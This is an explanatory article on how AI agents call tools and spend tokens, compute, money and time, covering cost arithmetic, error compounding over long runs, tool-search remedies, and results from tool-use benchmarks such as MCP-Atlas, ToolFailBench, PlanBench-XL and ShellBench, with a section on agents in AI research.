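# How AI agents use and manage outside resources, and what their limits mean for self-improvement

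## How an AI agent uses tools and what it spends

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the job or something stops it. A language model alone only turns text into more text, so it cannot look up today's exchange rate, open a company's sales records or check whether a program runs. For these tasks an agent depends on search engines, databases, code runners, paid services and rented computers, and every use of them takes money, time or tokens (the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that models read and write). What an agent can accomplish therefore depends on both how much money, time and tokens it has and how well it uses them. People easily confuse the two, because an agent that has run out of money looks the same whether its budget was too small or it wasted the money.

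The basic design of tool-using agents dates from the early 2020s. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues had a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia article. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues trained a model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. Those runs were short, but the AI company Anthropic says on its product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

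### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager types "find last year's sales and plot them". The model has no sales figures and no means of drawing, but a developer has supplied a list of tools along with the request, such as one that queries the company's database and another that runs Python code. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it names the database tool and asks for total sales in each month of 2025. The model then stops and the harness takes over, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in its guide for programmers, *How tool use works*. The harness (some authors say "scaffold") is the ordinary software around the model that carries out tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits.

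The harness runs the query and sends the model a new request containing the manager's message, the model's tool call and the twelve monthly totals. All of this is in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The model next chooses to write a Python script that charts the totals. If the script misspells a column name, the harness returns an error message instead of the chart, and the model can correct the script and try again. Once the chart exists, the model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the loop ends.

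A loop can also end before the task is finished. The model may reach a cap on the length of its output, or refuse to continue. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run in a loop on the provider's servers, and Anthropic limits the number of rounds there too. At the limit, the service returns the unfinished work, and the developer has to send it back for the model to continue. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, allows at most 100 tool calls per task in its tool-use benchmark, MCP-Atlas.

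Within such limits, the model's choices determine most of the resources a task uses. In the sales example, it could have requested all 400,000 individual sales and left the totals to be calculated later. At best, the manager would have received the same chart, from more than 30,000 times as many rows. Sometimes the most efficient choice is to use no tool. Anthropic advises developers not to use tools for summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions, because every call adds at least one round trip between model and harness, and on a light task that overhead can exceed the work itself.

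### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

The model sees a developer's description of a tool, not the tool's code. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, the description contains a unique name, a plain-language account of what the tool does and an input schema, which is a formal list of the tool's parameters and their types. The sales tool's description might contain the name "query_sales", a sentence explaining that it returns totals for a period, and a schema with a start date, an end date and a choice between days, months and years. A developer can also add an output schema and hints about the tool's behaviour.

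*MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes MCP as a protocol for connecting AI applications to tools, data and services. Without a shared standard, developers need a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a service. MCP avoids this by standardizing the messages. The harness requests a list of tools from a server (here, the program that offers the tools), calls one by name with arguments, and receives text, images or structured data in a set format. A protocol error means that the request had the wrong structure, which models can rarely fix. A tool execution error, caused for example by a date in the wrong format or a failure in the service behind the tool, comes with an explanation that the model can use to try again.

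According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times as often as at the start of the year, and the company's directory listed over 950 servers. The version released that month made the protocol stateless, so a server can no longer rely on an open connection to link one call to the next. A server that manages a shopping basket, for example, now returns an identifier that the model has to repeat in every later call. The identifier takes up a small amount of the context window, leaving less room for everything else.

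The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for what a tool costs or how long it takes. A developer can put these facts in the tool's free-text description, and the specification suggests doing so for a related limit, when an unused basket expires. If the description omits them, the agent has to infer them from experience or do without.

### The resources in play

An agent at work draws on at least six kinds of resource.

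- Tokens, which providers meter much as a utility meters electricity. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Tool descriptions count as text that the model reads, in Anthropic's pricing, whether or not the model uses the tools. In October 2025 a single tool for running shell commands added 245 tokens to each request, as Anthropic listed it; 25 tools of that size would take up about 6,000 tokens before the user had typed a word.
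- Room in the context window. Several Claude models of spring 2026 take in up to a million tokens, by Anthropic's account. Long runs can fill even that. The software can then replace older text with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The run continues, though a summary may drop a detail that turns out to matter.
- Money for paid services. A web search cost one cent in March 2026, on Anthropic's price list. The results cost extra, since the model has to read them, and Anthropic counts them as input again in later turns. Reading 5,000 tokens of results once, at Fable 5.2's full price, comes to four cents, so the reading can easily cost more than the search.
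- Computer time. Anthropic gave each organisation 50 free hours of code execution a day and charged five cents an hour for each container (an isolated workspace on a server) after that. Drawing a sales chart takes seconds of it. Training even a small AI model takes much more, on more expensive machines.
- Clock time. Each call waits for another machine and sometimes for a person, because the Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call. Money can buy some of this time back: for double the token price, Anthropic offers a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as quickly.
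- Outside data. Here permission often matters more than price. A server may show an agent only the tools that its user's access rights cover, and an agent with a generous budget still cannot read a database that is closed to it.

In the basic loop, every request resends the whole conversation, so the total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of calls. If the first request has *b* tokens and each call, with its result, adds *a* more, a run with *n* calls makes *n* + 1 requests, and the model reads (*n* + 1)*b* + *an*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. With *b* = 3,000 and *a* = 2,000, a run of three calls reads 24,000 tokens, which costs 19 cents at Fable 5.2's price. A run of thirty calls reads just over a million tokens and costs about $8.20, which is more than forty times as much for ten times as many calls.

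Caching reduces this cost considerably. The provider stores text that the model has recently processed and charges less for reading it again, 20 cents per million tokens for Fable 5.2. If every repeated token came from the cache, reading the input for the thirty-call run would cost about 70 cents, excluding any fee for storing the text. The saving depends on the repeated text staying identical, which is one reason servers using the Model Context Protocol are asked to list their tools in the same order every time.

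### Internal and external budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict what resources they will use, divides those resources into two budgets. The internal budget is the computation an agent uses to think and write, usually counted in tokens. In one example, the agent has 2,500 tokens to solve a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a run that exceeds the cap counts as a failure. The external budget is what an agent's actions use up in the world. In a simulated warehouse, the agent buys and allocates stock over 24 weeks, and each decision commits dollars, weeks and storage space.

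If an agent uses *c*₁ new tokens in its first turn, *c*₂ in its second and so on, its internal spending up to turn *k* is *C*ₖ = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ. Its remaining spending is *R*ₖ = *C*ₙ − *C*ₖ, where *n* is the last turn. External spending needs a separate running total for each resource, each with its own cap, and these totals affect one another. In the warehouse, more stock can raise revenue but takes up space, and borrowing increases cash now but requires repayments later. An agent can measure *C*ₖ directly but can only estimate *R*ₖ, because *C*ₙ is unknown until the run ends.

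An agent spends its internal budget on reasoning and its external budget on tools such as search, but both can be measured in dollars because tokens also cost money. At $40 per million tokens, 25,000 tokens of written reasoning cost $1, the same as a hundred one-cent searches, not counting the tokens used to read the results. An agent can often trade reasoning for searches or the reverse, by running several searches and thinking less or by thinking longer about which search to run.

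### Three separate skills

The most basic ability an agent needs to manage all this well is calling tools correctly. According to Scale AI, the agent must find the right tool in a crowded list, supply the right kind of parameters, recover from errors and combine the results into an accurate answer. In a typical MCP-Atlas task, the agent must find the IPO prices of Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft and calculate the percentage gap between the lowest and the highest. It sees 10 to 25 tools and usually needs three to seven of them, and several of the others are plausible decoys.

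Lin and colleagues use the term budget awareness for an agent's ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much more the task will take and whether the agent can still finish it. They measure this separately from success at the task. The manager's agent may write flawless database queries and still be unable to estimate whether the chart will take two more calls or twenty.

Allocation means deciding how much of a limited budget to spend on each task, tool or experiment, and when to stop. Suppose the manager gives the agent five dollars to make charts for ten regions, and the first region's records are a mess. The agent could estimate quite accurately that cleaning them will cost four dollars and do it anyway, leaving one dollar for the other nine regions. Its tool calls and forecast would be correct, but most of the charts would still be missing. Someone who saw only the missing charts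 might conclude that five dollars was too little, even though the agent could have made nine of the ten charts by leaving the first region until last.

### AI research as work with tools

These skills matter beyond office work because AI companies now use agents to develop AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement. Some organisations use the term only for the stage at which people are no longer needed. *Technical primer*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies it to AI research that runs without human intervention, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor. AI research had not reached that stage by the end of November 2026. At that time, AISI described agents that write code and run experiments while people set the priorities and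 judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AI researchers need tools because they can seldom tell whether an idea works just by thinking about it. To test whether a change in training produces a better model, a researcher has to write the code, train one model with the change and one without, and compare them. An agent doing this follows the same loop as the agent with the sales chart, except that the harness starts a job on rented chips and the result may take hours to come back. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the work of research engineers and research scientists. The engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing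 resources. An agent that took over the scientists' job at these companies would therefore also have to divide a computing budget.

Anthropic goes further and argues that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", since these determine how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how soon results arrive. This is its answer to people who doubt that AI can progress without human judgement about which problems to choose. If most progress comes from trying things and fixing what breaks, it argues, agents can do most of the work. But if progress depends mostly on tools and resources, it could also be delayed, because research compute, the computing power that developers use for experiments, may run short however capable the agents are.

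In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used a group of agents to work on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment and so largely decided how to spend the money.

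## Why reliance on outside tools can limit an agent

### Errors compound over long runs

An agent that designs and runs its own experiments may make hundreds of tool calls, and a mistake in one call can spoil every later step that relies on it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, and any unrepaired error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 61%.

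Small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the number of steps an agent completes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s* as *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that each step succeeds. For a 50% chance of completing every step, *H* is about 34 at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

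Real errors are not independent, partly because a model reads its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but without written reasoning, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for today's agents.

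Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a related pattern in about 7,000 runs in which 22 models used software such as email, calendars and databases. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used. After a model called a tool that wasn't on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Successful runs kept closer to the list than failed runs by the same model on the same task, although an unusual tool can be a sensible choice.

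Differences between tasks also make the simple formula inaccurate, but in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 96% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of its 50-step tasks instead of 36%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half.

This clustering complicates a debate about whether agents fail at a steady rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested that they do. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks ranked by how long they take people. If the failure rate is steady, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord gave up the idea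 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton seemed to show that the risk of failure falls during a task.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a steady failure rate, can produce the same curve as a changing risk, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the information that the curve lacks. For five leading models in METR's older data, these attempts suggest that the risk rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

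Other measurements are just as mixed. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, a constant failure rate per step fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while the others show a threshold or a sudden cliff. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone would not explain the faster decline, because clustered errors leave more runs free of errors. The risk of error would also have to grow during a run. The 36% is therefore a baseline, or what *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls "a useful null model".

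How often an agent recovers from errors can matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about six in ten survive.

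The same researchers had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Many of these agents had the information they needed, but the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

Developers can also make an agent more reliable by repeating model calls and taking a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025), models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, in just over a million moves without a mistake. Each move went to a fresh model call, which was repeated until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with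 probability 1/(1 + *r*ᵏ), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. At 98% reliability and a lead of three votes, that probability is 99.999%, and the method uses about three times as many calls. It works only if the steps are small enough for the right answer to be the most likely one. Voting also cannot correct a wrong figure from a database.

### Tools fill the context window

Even a correct tool result keeps adding to the cost of a run, because the model rereads it on every later turn. For example, if a 10,000-token result arrives at turn 5 of a 40-turn run, the 35 later turns add 350,000 tokens of rereading. At the full price of Claude Fable 5.2, this costs $2.80. Caching reduces the cost to 7 cents, but the result still takes up the same space in the context window. Very long contexts can also cost more per token. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI charged double for GPT-5.4 once the input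 passed 272,000 tokens.

Tool descriptions can take up even more room. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools from five common workplace services fill about 55,000 tokens. The company had seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems. A long list also makes it harder to pick the right tool. Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* reports that Claude's choices become much worse once it has 30 to 50 tools.

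One remedy is to load tool descriptions only when the model needs them. The developer marks most tools as deferred, and the model starts with a search tool that takes up about 500 tokens. To open a ticket on the coding site GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github", and the service adds the three to five closest matches at the current point in the conversation. The cache still works because nothing is added at the beginning. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the starting load from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

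Anthropic's internal tests also showed better accuracy with large tool collections. Claude Opus 4 rose from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI introduced its own tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and tested it on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks. Total token use fell by 47% with no change in accuracy, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 with native computer use and a finance-focused enterprise bundle*. Both companies saved tokens, but the gain in accuracy may depend on the model and the tools.

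Another remedy is to keep large results out of the context window. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record. In the basic loop, the model reads the transcript and writes it out again in the next tool call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* estimates that this can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model instead writes a short script that fetches the transcript and adds it to the record, the text never enters the context window.

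Anthropic calculates that calling tools from code and loading only the necessary tool descriptions can cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. This example is favourable because the model doesn't have to read the transcript. On complex research tasks, where the model must read some of what it finds, calling tools from code cut average use by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297.

In February 2026 Anthropic applied the same method to web search, letting Claude write code to filter pages before reading them. Across two search benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 11% and input tokens fell by 24%, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, however, price-weighted token use went up. The filtering code is made of output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

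According to its documentation, OpenAI now offers both remedies too, loading tool descriptions only when they are needed and combining tool calls in code. Running code written by a model requires a secure workspace, resource limits and monitoring, all of which cost money. The code can also filter out an unusual entry that would have changed the model's conclusion. Anthropic therefore considers combining calls in code less useful when the model should examine all the intermediate results.

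### Spending on one task takes from another

When an agent has a limited number of calls, each call it makes on one task leaves fewer for others. The opportunity cost of a call is the value of the best other use the agent could have made of it. The problem grows when agents share an account. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which several problems share one budget, cites a finding that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex manage at least three agents at once in a given week.

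Resource rationality, an idea from cognitive science, means using limited computation to get the most expected value. It implies that an agent should continue a task only while the expected gain from the next call exceeds the value of the best other use of that call.

Suppose an agent has ten search calls to divide between two equally valuable tasks. Each search for a current price has an 80% chance of success, and each search for an old contract in a badly labelled archive has a 15% chance. If the searches are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* searches succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ for the price and 1 − 0.85ⁿ for the contract.

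| Calls for price / contract | Price found | Contract found | Expected tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 / 5 | 99.97% | 56% | 1.56 |
| 2 / 8 | 96% | 73% | 1.69 |
| 1 / 9 | 80% | 77% | 1.57 |

The equal split wastes calls on a price the agent has almost certainly found already. A second call for the price adds 16 percentage points to the chance of finding it, while a ninth search for the contract would add only 4. A third call for the price would add 3.2 points, less than the 4.8 from an eighth search for the contract. The rule therefore gives two calls to the price and eight to the contract.

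An agent that can tell when it has found the price does better than one that uses the best fixed split of calls. If it searches for the price until it succeeds and then uses every remaining call on the contract, it completes 1.76 tasks on average.

The rule is harder to apply when a task produces nothing useful until its last step. If the contract search always took exactly eight calls, the first seven would each appear to add nothing, so an agent that looked one call ahead would never begin. The agent has to compare whole plans instead. With a total budget *B*, it should choose an amount *b*ᵢ for each task to maximize the sum of the success probabilities *P*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ), without the amounts adding up to more than *B*. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size.

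Both calculations assume the success probabilities are known. A real agent has to estimate them, which also uses tokens. When it knows nothing about either task, an equal split may be a reasonable start, provided it revises the split as results come in.

### Outside services set limits of their own

Better reasoning can reduce the number of requests a task needs, but it cannot make a service accept them faster. Suppose an agent needs 6,000 records from a service that supplies one record per request and accepts 60 requests a minute. Collecting them takes at least 100 minutes. If the agent then needs 50 minutes to reason about the data, the job takes at least 150 minutes, and instant reasoning would only cut that to 100. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. The same limit applies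 to AI research as a whole.

Services also fail. If a task needs five services at once and each is independently available 99% of the time, all five are available only about 95% of the time. The model itself often runs on an outside company's servers, so the agent can lose access to it too. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

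Retrying a request can repeat an action that already succeeded. If an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a unique identifier to each request so that the service could recognise a repeat cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. This protection can fail when the model rewords the request and the harness derives a new identifier from the new wording.

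Changes to a service can be harder to notice than failures. Renaming a parameter makes the old call return an error message, but if the operator starts reporting sales in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the call still works and returns a believable number. In one experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

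### Tools also relieve limits

Using tools can make an agent more reliable than its model would be alone. Sinha and colleagues point out that tools move work to programs, which avoid the mistakes the model might make. In their running-total experiment, a few lines of Python could have added the numbers correctly.

A tool improves accuracy when the agent calls it correctly and gets the right answer back more often than the model would be right without it. Suppose a model multiplies large numbers correctly 90% of the time and calls a calculator correctly 98% of the time. Using the calculator reduces its error rate from 10% to 2%. Now suppose the same model answers a factual question correctly 90% of the time from memory and writes a correct search query 98% of the time. If the search engine returns the right answer to 85% of correct queries, and the model trusts whatever it finds, searching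 lowers its accuracy to about 83% (0.98 × 0.85).

A test suite, a set of programs that check whether other code works, helps in a different way, by exposing errors. Suppose a model writes correct code 70% of the time, and the tests pass all correct code and catch 90% of faulty code. If the model rewrites each rejected program once, with the same 70% success rate, about 89% of the programs end up correct. Asking a model to reconsider its work without new evidence is less dependable, and Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which this sometimes made the reasoning worse. Tests help because their results do not depend on the model's judgment of its own code.

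Code can also reduce the number of steps at which an agent might go wrong. If an agent makes twenty separate decisions, each with a 98% chance of being right, it gets all of them right about 67% of the time. One script that makes the same twenty calls would do better even with a 90% chance of being right. Measured gains are smaller than in this example. When Anthropic let Claude call its tools from code, accuracy on a test of general assistant tasks rose from 46.5% to 51.2%.

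*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding more scaffolding, the software around a model, did not consistently improve reliability. A new tool or checking step can prevent one kind of error, but it also gives the agent another description to read and another call to get right.

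## Tests of whether agents call tools correctly

Researchers measure tool use with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that leading models are fairly good at picking the right function for a single request, but do much worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. If a request omits a detail the tool requires, such as a date, models tend to make it up instead of asking. Many of these results come from older models, but benchmarks published in 2026 show some of the same weaknesses in newer ones.

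### Short tasks with real services

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that human experts wrote for 36 real servers with 220 tools. Nearly every task requires tools from at least two servers, and the request never names them. On average, 11 of the 15 tools the agent is offered are distractors. Because the servers are real, the agent also runs into rate limits, results split over several pages and temporary errors.

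To score an agent's answer, the researchers divide the correct answer into separate factual claims, usually about five. An AI judge gives the agent one point, half a point or nothing for each claim, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the points. An agent that gets three of four claims right therefore passes with an incomplete answer. How an agent reached its answer doesn't affect the score.

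In April 2026, Scale AI replaced its limit of 20 turns per task with a limit of 100 tool calls. The old limit put models that make one call per turn at a disadvantage against models that make several at once. Claude Opus 4.5 led the old ranking with 62.3% and now scores 69.8%. At the same time, Scale AI upgraded the judge and started retrying after temporary tool errors, so the new limit may explain only part of the rise.

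Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate of the 20 models, at 82.2%, and the top pass rate on Scale AI's leaderboard is now 83.6%. The 20 models predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, so today's best agents may do better. Bandi and colleagues had three AI judges score the same answers, and a model's pass rate varied by 2 to 5 percentage points between judges, so small gaps between models mean little.

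An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 63% to misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results. The other 37% were tool-use errors, such as choosing the wrong tool, sending a badly formed request or making no call at all.

The mix of failures also changes as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about 8% of all tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.7, on less than 1%. But the share of tasks that failed because the model combined its results wrongly rose from about 2% to 5%. Opus 4.7 collected more of the evidence, but its overall pass rate rose by only 2.3 points, to 79.1%.

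### What goes wrong around a single call

A wrong final answer alone does not show whether an agent failed to call a tool or ignored its result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these cases with 1,000 short questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, of which 750 require a tool and 250 do not. Its mock tools return preset values that contradict what a model probably remembers. If a model remembers a share price of $180 and the tool returns $212, an answer of $180 means the model skipped the call or ignored the result, and the log shows which.

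The table gives results for five of the 19 models. The first four columns show shares of the questions that require a tool, and the last column shows a share of the questions that don't.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Made a needless call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
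| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

Grok 4.3 had the best score. On questions that require a tool, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by skipping the call. Needless calls were rare except in two Llama models. Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B and made no needless calls, so training probably matters more than size. The models ignored tool results most often in finance, at a median rate of 12%, compared with less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures compete with the tool's result.

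The 19 models tested include some from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only smaller or older ones, so current agents may score higher than 86%. The questions are also simpler than real work, because each one either clearly needs a tool or clearly doesn't. The test doesn't cover cases such as an agent searching a third time for a price it has already found, so a model that makes no needless calls here might still make many in a longer task.

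### Finding a tool among 1,665

Tool search helps only if the agent picks the right tool from the results. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 simulated tools. Each search returns at most 30 tools, each task requires at least five different calls, and the agent has 100 turns. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 52%.

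The researchers then looked at failed runs and examined the calls that brought the agent no closer to an answer. Before 78% of these calls, the model's searches had already returned a tool that would have helped. Models tended to pick tools from their latest searches, even when an older result was more useful. Forgetting explains only part of the problem, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool came up again after the run had gone wrong, and the models still often didn't choose it.

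More searching did little to fix this. In a harder version of the test, with some tools disabled, Liu and colleagues told each model to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points. Even this gain may overstate the benefit, because the models got the instruction only when their answers were wrong, a signal that an agent in real use would not have.

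Searching still matters, since the models that discovered more kinds of information generally solved more tasks. But the number of turns did not predict success well. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 58 turns per task and solved 52% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20 turns and solved 77%.

Models also differ in what they do when they can't solve a task. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of its failures, despite being told that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 91% of its failures. Both behaviours score zero, but continued searching costs far more to run.

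### Tools that fail or keep state

Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the useful tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to a solution. GPT-5.4's score fell from 52% to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest.

Tool faults that produced no error message did the most damage. In one example, a tool returns the word "tuna" instead of the status of a refund. Across four models, agents passed a value from a silently failing tool into a later call 42% of the time, but they never did this when the tool returned an explicit error message.

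*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses using ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks that each contain a fault the agent can work around, such as a service timing out or two sources disagreeing. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45%. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of the tasks in which a result arrived in an unexpected format, but only 28% of those in which part of its request got lost or changed on the way to the tool.

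When given hints about how to recover, the agents completed many of the tasks they had failed. Extra computation helped less. The agents often had enough budget to recover but did not work out what had gone wrong. Because every task contains a fault, the scores measure recovery and are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared four kinds of disturbance in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Changes to what the tools returned did more harm than changes to the user's request, the tool descriptions or the running conditions.

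An agent cannot handle such faults just by changing how much it trusts its tools. A model succeeds in ToolFailBench by accepting a value that contradicts its memory, but in PlanBench-XL it sometimes has to reject a value that looks usable. A careful agent would compare a surprising value with a second source, but that takes another call, and checking every value this way could double the number of calls in a task.

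Some tools also keep state, meaning that one call changes what later calls find. A careless retry can therefore repeat an order or payment. *ComplexMCP* (2026) provides a test environment with more than 150 interdependent tools, some of which record messages, purchases and other actions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single pass rate does not show how consistent an agent is. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The tasks are modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and each comes with a workspace of emails, calendars and other files, some of them out of date. The study, run in November 2026, covered 12 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort in 53,100 runs.

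GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score. The last column of the table shows what its results would have been if every attempt at every task had an independent 62.5% chance of success.

| Result | Average of all agents | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with independent attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 61.2% | 75.1% | 94.7% |
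| Three successes in three | 28.2% | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra's successes cluster on certain tasks, as errors did in the long runs discussed earlier. In three attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on about 49% of tasks, failed every time on 25% and had mixed results on the remaining 26%. Repeated attempts can help with the mixed group, at up to three times the cost, but only if someone can tell which attempt was right. For the tasks Astra failed every time, the user probably needs a better model or harness.

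Some of the inconsistency comes from the scoring. Another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 90 of the tasks. When the researchers had 40 unchanged answers judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

The scoring is also strict. An agent must meet every requirement to pass, so its score can understate how often it chooses correctly. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, mostly because they didn't name the files they had relied on. Without the requirements to name sources and reject outdated information, Astra's overall score would rise from 62.5% to 74.7%.

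### The same score at different prices

The choice of harness made little difference to the average score in ShellBench. Average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses, and from 18.8% to 62.5% across the 12 models. The harness made a larger difference for some models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 64.7% of attempts in a harness called Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each harness has its own instructions, tools and software, so the study cannot show which of these caused the difference.

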